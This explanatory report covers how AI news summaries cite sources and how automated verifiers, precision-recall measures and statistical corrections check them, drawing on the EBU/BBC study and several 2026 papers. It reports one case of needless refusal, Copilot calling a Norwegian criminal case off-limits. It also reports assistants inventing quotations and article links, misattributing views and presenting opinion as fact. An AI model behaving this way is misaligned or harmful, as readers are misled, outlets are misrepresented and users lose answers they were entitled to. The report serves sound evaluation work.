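# Checking AI-Generated Summaries of News and Web Pages: What Automated Fact-Checking and Bias Assessment Can and Cannot Verify

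## How an AI summary gets its links, and what checking it means

An AI summary is text that a language model writes from news articles or other web pages. Examples include the paragraph at the top of many Google search results, the answers that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini give to questions about current events, and the long reports that "deep research" tools assemble from hundreds of pages. Most of these summaries have citations, which are links presented as sources for their statements. Checking a summary involves several separate tasks, and software does some of them much better than others.

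Google's summaries have the largest audience. In *I/O 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and that AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, had over 1 billion. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by October, according to the Alphabet figures that Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the company's own counts, and some of those users presumably scroll past the summaries. Surveys come closer to measuring actual reading. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults, and 72% of those under 30, said they ever read them.

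News is a smaller part of this. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people across the markets surveyed get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call it their main source. About a third of these users ask for summaries, and another third ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. Only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original article, compared with 19% from search. But only 9% of people in the markets this figure covers use chatbots for news, so the 4% may be close to half of them. People also tend to overstate their good habits in such surveys. A randomized field experiment cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, which suggests that many readers read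 only the summary.

### From a question to a linked answer

Nearly all of these products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches pages and the model then writes its answer from them. A model without retrieval answers from what it retained in training, which can't include this morning's news, and it gives the reader no links to check.

Google explains the procedure in a guide for programmers, *Grounding with Google Search*, using the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The model first analyzes the question and determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes queries (here "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024") and the search engine runs them. For broader questions, it writes a wider range of queries, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In its advice to website owners, Google gives the example of a question about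 how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. As a result, some of the pages used for a summary answer questions that the reader did not ask.

Next, the system selects its material. According to Google documentation reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the system behind AI Overviews examines the top-ranked results for relevance to the query and passes snippets, or excerpts, from them to the model. The model may therefore never receive a correction or qualification that appears eight paragraphs further down in the article.

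In the football example, the model then writes that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and, in a second sentence, that this was Spain's record fourth title. Along with the text, the system returns a list of the pages it drew on, one from aljazeera.com and one from uefa.com, and a table that matches parts of the answer to those pages. The table matches positions 0 to 85 to the first page and positions 86 to 210 to both. A few lines of code then insert the links, which readers see as small clickable numbers, at the end of each part. The code works from the back of the text to the front so that inserting one link doesn't shift the positions of those still to be added.

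Readers may not see every link, either. Google's systems choose which links to display by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources, so the visible links are an incomplete record of what went into the answer.

Systems differ in when they match statements to pages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main approaches on four datasets. In generation-time citation, the model writes the link markers into its sentences as it drafts them. This takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, notes that prompting a model to do it depends on the model following formatting instructions precisely. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the answer first and then attaches links. It may match the draft's text against the retrieved passages, as *VeriCite* (2025) describes, or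 trace each statement back through the model's internal signals, which takes more computing. Saxena and colleagues found that post-hoc methods linked more of the statements and kept the links reasonably correct, while generation-time methods linked fewer statements but more accurately. Retrieval mattered most under both approaches, because a system cannot cite a page it never found. They recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses.

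The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) covers post-hoc citation, in which a system writes an answer entirely from the model's training and only then searches for evidence and revises. A link from such a system may well point to a page that agrees with the sentence, but the sentence did not come from that page. Google's search features have done something in between. *AI features and your website*, an earlier Google guide, describes models that look for more supporting pages while they are still generating the response.

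### What the basic design leaves untested

None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. The search engine ranks pages by topic, freshness and general signs of quality. The model turns excerpts into readable prose, and the matching step pairs a sentence with a passage that resembles it. If the top five pages all repeat the same mistake, the system summarizes the mistake and links to all five pages, even though every component has worked as intended. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that retrieval-augmented generation does not itself establish that a cited page opens, concerns the right topic or agrees with the sentence that cites it. In the basic design, about the closest thing to a fact check is Google's request that website owners check their own pages for factual errors, so that its AI responses represent those pages accurately.

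Companies can add further checks, and Google says it does. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026, covers how the company checks that responses and links are accurate, including before a response appears. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, still warns that the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to check important information in more than one place.

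A system that tested its own statements would need several more parts. It would have to split the text into atomic claims, single factual statements that a person or a program can understand and check without the surrounding text. The football sentence contains at least two, that Spain won the tournament and that the final ended 2-1. The system would then need a verifier, a model that assesses whether evidence supports a claim. Given the cited page as evidence, a verifier can catch a link to a page that doesn't support the claim. Some research systems already include a verifier.

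Catching a false claim takes more than comparing the summary with the cited page, because the page itself may be wrong. The system needs evidence retrieval, a search for other documents that could confirm or refute the claim, preferably ones that did not copy it from the cited page. It then uses them to reach a verdict: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. It must also be able to abstain, or give no verdict, when the evidence does not settle the matter, because otherwise it would have to guess.

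### Four questions

Suppose a bridge opened in 1947, but a local newspaper misprints the year as 1974. An AI summary repeats "1974" and links to the article. The link works and the article supports the claim, so a check that only compares the summary with its source will pass the summary, even though the year is wrong.

If the model instead writes "1947", the correct date from its training, and links to the same article, the claim is true but the page contradicts it. A reader who clicks the link will reasonably conclude that the summary is wrong.

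In the last version of this example, the newspaper has the date right, and most of its article is about cracks that engineers found in the bridge last month. Someone asks an assistant about the bridge and gets the opening date, the length and the architect's name. Each claim is true and has a working link to a page that supports it, but the summary as a whole is unfair because it leaves out the cracks, so a driver who relied on it would be badly informed.

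A claim is supported if the cited page contains the same information, and accurate if it is true, whatever the page contains. Many published studies call support "grounding", and Onweller and colleagues use "Fact Check" for a score that measures whether the cited page backs the claim. A paper's "factual accuracy" may therefore measure only support, not whether claims are true. A summary can also be unfair through omission, which is leaving out a fact that a reader needs to understand what is stated, as with the cracks, or through selective reporting, which is giving a true figure or fact while leaving out others that would change its meaning.

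A credibility score, which rates how reliable a website is in general, is quick to consult but can't replace checking the individual claims. Good newspapers sometimes swap digits too, and a model can misreport a good page as easily as a poor one. In their study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the support for the claims were largely independent.

Working links often lead to pages that don't support the claims citing them. Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models write research reports on 130 queries, then fetched the pages that the reports cited. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, every link opened and 94% of the pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. When the team let the same model take more search steps, from 2 up to 150, support fell from 79% to 17%, while the share of working, relevant links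 stayed above 92%. A language model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and it marked uncertain cases as failures. The team calibrated it against 50 to 100 manual reviews. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the gap is much too large for that uncertainty to explain.

Support and accuracy can also differ in real AI summaries. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured both in AI Overviews on health questions, using physician-written rubrics to judge accuracy, and found no relation between them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. The missing support is a reason to doubt the advice, but someone would have to consult other medical evidence to determine whether it is sound.

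The four questions also differ in what a checker needs to answer them. A web request is enough to show whether a link opens. Checking whether the page supports the summary requires the page's text, and checking whether the summary is accurate requires evidence from elsewhere. Assessing fairness requires some idea of what the summary could have included and a judgment about what the reader needed to know. Failing an early check doesn't decide the later ones, since a statement can be true even if its link is dead.

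### Precision and recall

Automated checkers make mistakes too, and precision and recall measure them. For a verifier that looks for unsupported claims, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of the unsupported claims that it finds.

Say a set of summaries contains 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported. The verifier flags 8 claims, and 6 of those are unsupported. Its precision is 75%, because 6 of its 8 flags are correct, and its recall is 60%, because it catches 6 of the 10 unsupported claims. The other two flags are false alarms, and four unsupported claims go through. A verifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%. When errors are rare, a buyer can learn little from "percent correct" alone, because a verifier that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of these 100 claims while catching no errors.

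Precision and recall also depend on which kind of claim the verifier is scored on finding. The same verifier passes 92 claims, of which 88 are supported. If it is scored on finding supported claims, its precision becomes 96% and its recall 98%. A vendor could honestly publish either this pair of figures or the earlier one.

Whether to favor precision or recall depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. An editor who reads every flagged claim can tolerate false alarms and should want high recall. A product that deletes flagged sentences without human review needs high precision, or it will delete good reporting.

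### The Eastmere example

Eastmere is an invented town. A resident asks an assistant about crime there and receives this invented summary, with three links:

> Burglaries in Eastmere rose 40% last year (link 1). Residents blame the closure of the police station (link 2). The council has refused to reopen it (link 3).

Page 1, behind the first link, reports a rise from 10 burglaries to 14. Page 2 quotes two residents, one of whom blames the closure. According to page 3, the council postponed its decision to March. Police tables, which the summary does not link to, show 30 burglaries in Eastmere five years ago.

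## What journalists find wrong in AI news answers

The Eastmere summary is made up, but journalists who reviewed real AI answers found the same kinds of mistake. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such reviews with the BBC and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The assistants gave their answers in May and June of that year, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them, so the percentages may not hold for current products. The kinds of error have dated less, and checkers need to know them.

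### How the study worked

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, which came from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some also asked about local stories. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material, for example "Use NPR sources where possible." In total, 271 journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers, and the main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

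The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had produced it. They gave one rating for accuracy and a separate one for direct quotations. They also rated whether the sources cited supported the answer's claims, whether it kept opinion apart from fact, whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria had a similar threshold. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

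### The results

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Opinion presented as fact was a significant issue in 6%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant issue with those quotations.

These are percentages of answers, not of individual claims, so the 45% does not mean that 45% of the statements were wrong. An entirely correct answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

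The assistants differed a great deal. The percentages below are for significant issues, and the accuracy column leaves out quotations.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Without Gemini, the 45% would be about 34%, and the 31% for sourcing would be 18%. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, typically a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with no link or with a link to another outlet. Yet it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, by a small margin, so the quality of an assistant's sourcing was a poor guide to whether it got its facts right.

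The instruction at the start of each question may explain part of Gemini's result. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Few ordinary users type such an instruction, so the 72% figure may overstate how often they would encounter the problem.

Results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had particular difficulty with fast-changing stories, detailed figures and disputes where it matters who claimed what.

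The assistants also hardly ever declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. At least one of those refusals was itself a mistake, as Copilot said a major Norwegian criminal case was off-limits. A BBC reviewer complained that Gemini gave an explanation the evidence didn't supply, when the right answer was "we don't know".

### The BBC's comparison over time

The BBC ran an earlier round on its own and published it in February 2025. Owen (2025) reports that the BBC gave the same four assistants access to its website and had its journalists review the answers on topics they had expertise in. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations sourced to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

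In the second round, the BBC's figure fell to 37%. Neither BBC figure is directly comparable with the 45%, which covers all 22 broadcasters and only the core questions. The 37% comes from 237 BBC answers in English, including answers to the BBC's own additional questions. Individual broadcasters' results on the core questions ranged from 26% to 67%, so the average depends heavily on which broadcasters take part and could rise or fall even if the assistants did not change.

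Even the BBC's own comparison is rough. If the answers are treated as random samples, the 14-point fall has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Chance could explain the fall in significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, which may have reduced the improvement, but the second round probably had fewer questions about breaking news, which would have made it easier for the assistants.

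### Six kinds of error

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, sorts the journalists' findings into 38 "failure modes". Six broader kinds of error matter most for checking a summary. They differ in which of the four questions they affect: whether the link opens, the page supports the claim, the claim is accurate, and the summary is fair.

Answers that contain outdated facts are inaccurate, but the sources they cite often support them. When Canada's CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot had correctly reproduced its source, a CBC story from 2023. A verifier that reads only the cited page will pass this answer unless it also considers the page's date. Sometimes the error is clear from the answer alone. In late May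 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Altered and invented quotations are inaccurate, and the cited sources don't support them. The BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. In the BBC article that Perplexity cited, the union leader Sharon Graham objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The meaning is close enough that a verifier might accept it, though a simple text search would not find the quoted words in the article. The answer also had two more quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else.

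Czech Radio found that Copilot had presented an opinion as fact. Copilot wrote, without attribution, that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. The page supports only the claim that Vondra holds this view, so the answer fails on support. It also fails on fairness, because the reader can't tell that a politician is arguing a case. To catch this, a verifier has to compare who makes the claim in the answer and in the source, as well as what the words mean.

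An AI answer can pass every other check and still be unfair because it leaves out context. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are on the cited page, but the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would think the share was 11%, but it was 86% of the events examined in detail. The word "analyzed" is also inaccurate, strictly speaking, but a checker focused on the numbers would probably miss that.

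AI answers can attribute an accurate quote to the wrong person. ChatGPT said President Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the quote came from his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The page ChatGPT cited, from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, named her correctly, so the claim was both inaccurate and unsupported by its source. Broadcasters objected most when answers misattributed views to them. Gemini listed Sweden's SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, which SVT's reviewer called "deeply troubling" because SVT itself had not criticized him.

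AI news answers sometimes link to articles that do not exist. ChatGPT gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP links to RTP articles that its online team confirmed were not real. The simplest check, opening the link, catches these. Such links can also harm the outlet. Norway's NRK, which also found invented links, pointed out that readers might think it had quietly removed a story. Other links open but do not lead to the source the answer credits. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC.

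The EBU toolkit describes a rarer error that is directly relevant to verdicts, in which an assistant treats a lack of evidence as a refutation. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The right verdict from that source was "not enough evidence."

### How far to trust the figures

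The test was easier than ordinary use in several ways. The EBU chose core questions on stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, without regard to difficulty, and nobody tried to trick the assistants. Because so many organizations had to coordinate, the team set the questions well in advance, which made them less likely to cover breaking news. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. However, the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material made the test harder, at least for Gemini.

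The reviewers judged how assistants handled journalism from the reviewers' own outlets. This helped them spot errors, since RTP, for example, is well placed to know whether an RTP article exists. But they also had an interest in the result, because broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, the EBU is pressing regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept reviewers from favoring any of the four, but a general dislike of AI answers could still have affected their ratings.

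Each broadcaster's project team rechecked every significant issue for clear evidence, and a central team then did a further check. Rechecking flagged problems mainly removes false alarms and does less to find problems the reviewers missed. The EBU report does not give a figure for how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating, and it acknowledges that differences in how reviewers applied the scale probably account for some of the spread between broadcasters. Such differences matter less for a dead link or a changed quotation, which anyone can confirm, than for a judgment that an answer needed more context.

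A bigger gap is that the study had no human-written answers for comparison. If the reviewers had also rated short answers by other journalists, without knowing who wrote them, some of those would surely have failed too, perhaps most often on context. The EBU accepts that all media organizations occasionally make such errors, and notes that they have procedures for correcting them. The 45% is good evidence that the assistants often fell short of the broadcasters' standards, but it can't show how much better a person would have done at the same task.

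No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure when covering an EBU event. The closest newer work is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of reports from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity's team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated their repeated answers to 22 questions by hand.

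Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both faults would fit easily into the 2025 toolkit. Results on false claims also vary with the test. In August, Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from multiple models when it asked about fakes and rumors circulating online. That same month, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked the propaganda.

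Journalists told the EBU that reviewing a single AI answer could take several hours, far longer than an ordinary reader would spend. The EBU (2025) wants to continue the research on a rolling basis but concedes that the method relies too heavily on human reviewers to run regularly at a larger scale.

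## Checking each claim against the page it cites

Journalists in the EBU study could spend hours on a single answer. Software can do part of that work, comparing each claim with the page it cites, for thousands of answers. The program splits the summary into atomic claims, matches them to links, fetches the linked pages and has a verifier label each claim. The labels show whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is accurate. People then check a sample of the labels, because verifiers also make mistakes.

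### Splitting the summary into claims

A sentence often contains several facts, and a verifier that reads the whole sentence may pass it because most of it is right. In their study of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the text into separate claims. They told it to extract claims that are specific, checkable, and understandable on their own, replacing pronouns with names, leaving out advice and opinions, and keeping attributions. If an overview reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July 2026, the model should extract the claim that Smith said so. Whether the law takes effect then is a different claim, which can't be verified from a page that only quotes Smith.

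The Eastmere summary yields three main claims:

1. Burglaries in Eastmere rose 40% last year.
2. Eastmere residents blame the closure of the police station for the rise in burglaries.
3. Eastmere's council has refused to reopen the police station.

The summary's last sentence refers to the police station only as "it," and the previous sentence doesn't say what residents blame the closure for. The extractor has to work out both from context. A wrong guess would make the verifier check a claim that isn't in the summary.

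Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked the claims that the model extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, a precision of 98%. But the model missed 273 facts, so its recall was 83%, and it missed at least one fact in 62 of the overviews. In the sample in the paper's appendix, the overview names ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as the channels showing the 2026 NFL draft, but the extracted claims cover all of them except ESPN.

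A verifier can't flag a claim that the extractor missed. In the Eastmere example, missing the claim about the council would leave the summary's worst error undetected. Across many summaries, missed facts matter less if they lack support about as often as the others. That assumption could easily be wrong if the sentences that are hard to split are also the ones that models garble. Xu and colleagues report that 11.0% of the extracted claims lacked support. If the missed facts lacked support twice as often, the figure for all facts would be about 13%.

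### Matching claims to links and fetching the pages

A link at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence, and readers usually cannot tell which. Onweller and colleagues wrote a program that finds links by fixed rules, without a language model, and applies each one to all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage. This suits writers who put one link after several related sentences. But if the Eastmere summary had only its third link, the program would compare the burglary claim with the page about the council, and the claim would fail the check.

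Agnoli and colleagues, who studied AI Overviews on health questions, followed Google's layout, treating each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and testing it only against the links attached to it. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited.

The next step is to check whether the cited pages exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025, gave in answer to research questions. When a link didn't open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A copy showed that the page had existed but had since disappeared. If they found no copy, they classified the address as hallucinated, meaning that the model had probably made it up.

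By this test, 3% to 13% of the links were hallucinated, depending on the model, and 5% to 18% did not open for one reason or the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of hallucinated links, 13.3%, and gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" pages may have existed without anyone saving a copy. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this kind of error makes the rates too high. The figures for links that don't open are more reliable, because the team did not count pages that refused access to its program as dead. When it tried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

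Invented addresses are also fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a tool that tests links, and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that didn't open fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. Newer models seem to need less help. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 12 of the 14 models produced working links more than 94% of the time.

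A cited page may exist but not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the papers that three models cited in answers to biomedical research questions. Nearly all of the papers existed, but only 37% of the citations fully supported the claim.

Even a page that exists can be hard to fetch. Xu and colleagues left out Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which tend to block automated visitors. For the few pages behind a paywall, they kept the visible part, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. Pages also change. The team found support for only 48% of the claims in overviews about weather and climate, mostly because the forecast pages had updated before its program reached them. A checker can avoid this by saving the cited pages when it saves the summary.

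### Labeling the claims

The verifier is often a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. It receives the claim, the text of the page and definitions of the possible labels. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, has labels for pages that support the claim, support part of it, contradict it, or offer too little material to tell, and a separate label for claims with no link. Under its instructions, the model must not count a page that failed to load as a contradiction. It must also judge separately whether the claim is true, so that good evidence from elsewhere doesn't improve the rating of a bad citation.

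With these labels, the Eastmere burglary claim passes. Page 1 reports a rise from 10 burglaries to 14, a 40% increase. The page may not include the figure "40%", so the verifier has to calculate it.

The claim about residents overgeneralizes, because only one of the two residents quoted on page 2 blames the closure. The page supports the narrower claim that one resident blames it, so the label should be partial support.

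Page 3 contradicts the claim that the council has refused to reopen the station, because it reports that the council has postponed its decision to March. A careless verifier could miss this, since the page and the claim both describe the same council and the same station, which is still closed. This check doesn't use the police tables with the older burglary figures, because the summary doesn't link to them.

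So the Eastmere summary has a support rate of one in three, or two in three if partial support counts. Counting partial support also makes a big difference in real studies. In *OpenBioRQ*, including the 47% of citations that gave partial support raises the rate from 37% to 84%. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support medical claims with word-for-word quotes. On a strict standard, the quotes supported 34% to 79% of claims, depending on the model, but for most models nearly all claims had at least partial support.

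Verifiers also differ in how strict they are, even with identical instructions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sourced to YouTube videos. They gave three language models the same claims, transcripts and instructions. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labeled roughly 4% to 6.5% of the claims unsupported, depending on the subject. GPT-5.2 labeled 12% to 19% unsupported, and most of the claims it flagged were overstatements, like the one about Eastmere's residents.

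Numbers need particular care because a number can appear on the cited page but refer to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers. A language model given the same evidence as the team's rule-based checker confirmed more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by instructing their verifier to check that each value belongs to the right person or thing.

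A checker's failure to confirm a number is weak evidence that the number is wrong. The rule-based checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but human reviewers could trace most of the numbers it didn't certify. A newsroom that deleted everything its checker couldn't confirm would lose a lot of correct material.

### Testing the verifier against people

The usual test of a verifier is to have people label a sample of claims without seeing its labels, then compare the two sets of labels. People don't always agree with each other, which limits how well any verifier can do. In the YouTube study, two annotators labeled the same 49 claims and agreed on 88% of them. The three models agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of a larger sample, and with the other on 90% to 95% of a different sample.

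Overall agreement doesn't show whether a verifier is too lenient or too strict. To find out, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, using 19 kinds of error that included wrong dates, reversed causes and overgeneralizations. One altered claim described the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions in calculus, as a finite sum, but cited a textbook that correctly defines it as an infinite one. A panel of models and a human reviewer settled the correct labels for 624 pairs of claims and links, and the team tested eight models on them.

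The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as wrong attributions and partial truths, and nearly all of the claims that had simply been reversed. But they also wrongly rejected many supported claims, from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. Paying more didn't reliably help. The most expensive of the eight models cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in how well they judged support were small enough to be chance.

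This was a single, deliberately difficult report in which the cited page supported the claim in only 18% of the pairs, so the error rates may differ on ordinary summaries. Still, Leung and colleagues belong to the same research group as Onweller and colleagues and built on their method, so overly strict judges may explain some of the low support rates in the earlier paper.

### Correcting the support rate for verifier errors

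If the verifier's error rates are known, a formula can correct the overall support rate. It needs two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported claims that the verifier passes, and specificity is the share of truly unsupported claims that it flags. (Specificity is the same thing as recall for a verifier whose job is to find unsupported claims.)

The claims that a verifier passes are a mixture of supported claims that it recognized and unsupported claims that it let through. As an equation:

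observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 - true rate) × (1 - specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)**

If 800 of 1,000 claims are supported, a verifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 720 of the supported claims and 40 of the 200 unsupported ones. The observed rate is therefore 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. The formula gives (0.76 + 0.80 - 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%, which is the true rate.

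Agnoli and colleagues used this formula in their health study. In September 2026, they submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Their verifier was HallOumi, a smaller model trained specifically to compare statements with source documents. It passed 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that had links and could be scored.

Two people then labeled 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had passed 51 of the 67 they judged supported, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It had flagged 30 of the 33 they judged unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. The corrected rate is (0.471 + 0.909 - 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 - 1), which is 0.380 / 0.670, or 56.7%.

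The correction makes the result less biased but less certain. It widens the 95% confidence interval from 46.1%–48.2% to 45.3%–68.6%, because it depends on only 100 hand-labeled statements. Collecting more overviews would hardly narrow this interval. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many hand labels.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the same verifier can overestimate or underestimate the share of supported claims, depending on the true share. When few claims are supported, wrongly accepted claims outnumber wrongly rejected ones and the observed rate is too high; when most are supported, the reverse happens. For HallOumi, the two errors balance at a true rate of about 28%, so its observed rate of 47.1% was very probably an underestimate.

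This method cannot correct for a poor verifier. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula in a study of scientific peer review, adds two conditions. The observed rate must be at least 1 minus the specificity, or the corrected rate will be negative, and the verifier's error rates must be the same throughout the material. A sensitivity measured on short weather summaries may be wrong for long medical ones.

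The formula also corrects only the total. It doesn't show which of HallOumi's verdicts were wrong, so although it is useful for comparing products, an editor can't use it to check a single summary.

### What the two larger comparisons found

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google. They received 7,583 overviews and checked 98,020 claims from them, using five labels.

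| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The support is broader or less precise | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover the study's unsupported claims, which make up 11.0% of the total. The cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other about it for 4.1% of all claims, and did not address another 7.0%. ("Omitted" here means missing from the cited pages. Elsewhere in this report, an omission is a fact missing from the summary.) One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another listed AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella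 festival, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS.

The 11.0% unsupported share could be too high or too low. More than half of the claims labeled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one social media page, and the team had not read those pages. If they supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because it requires the unread pages to support claims that other cited pages contradict.

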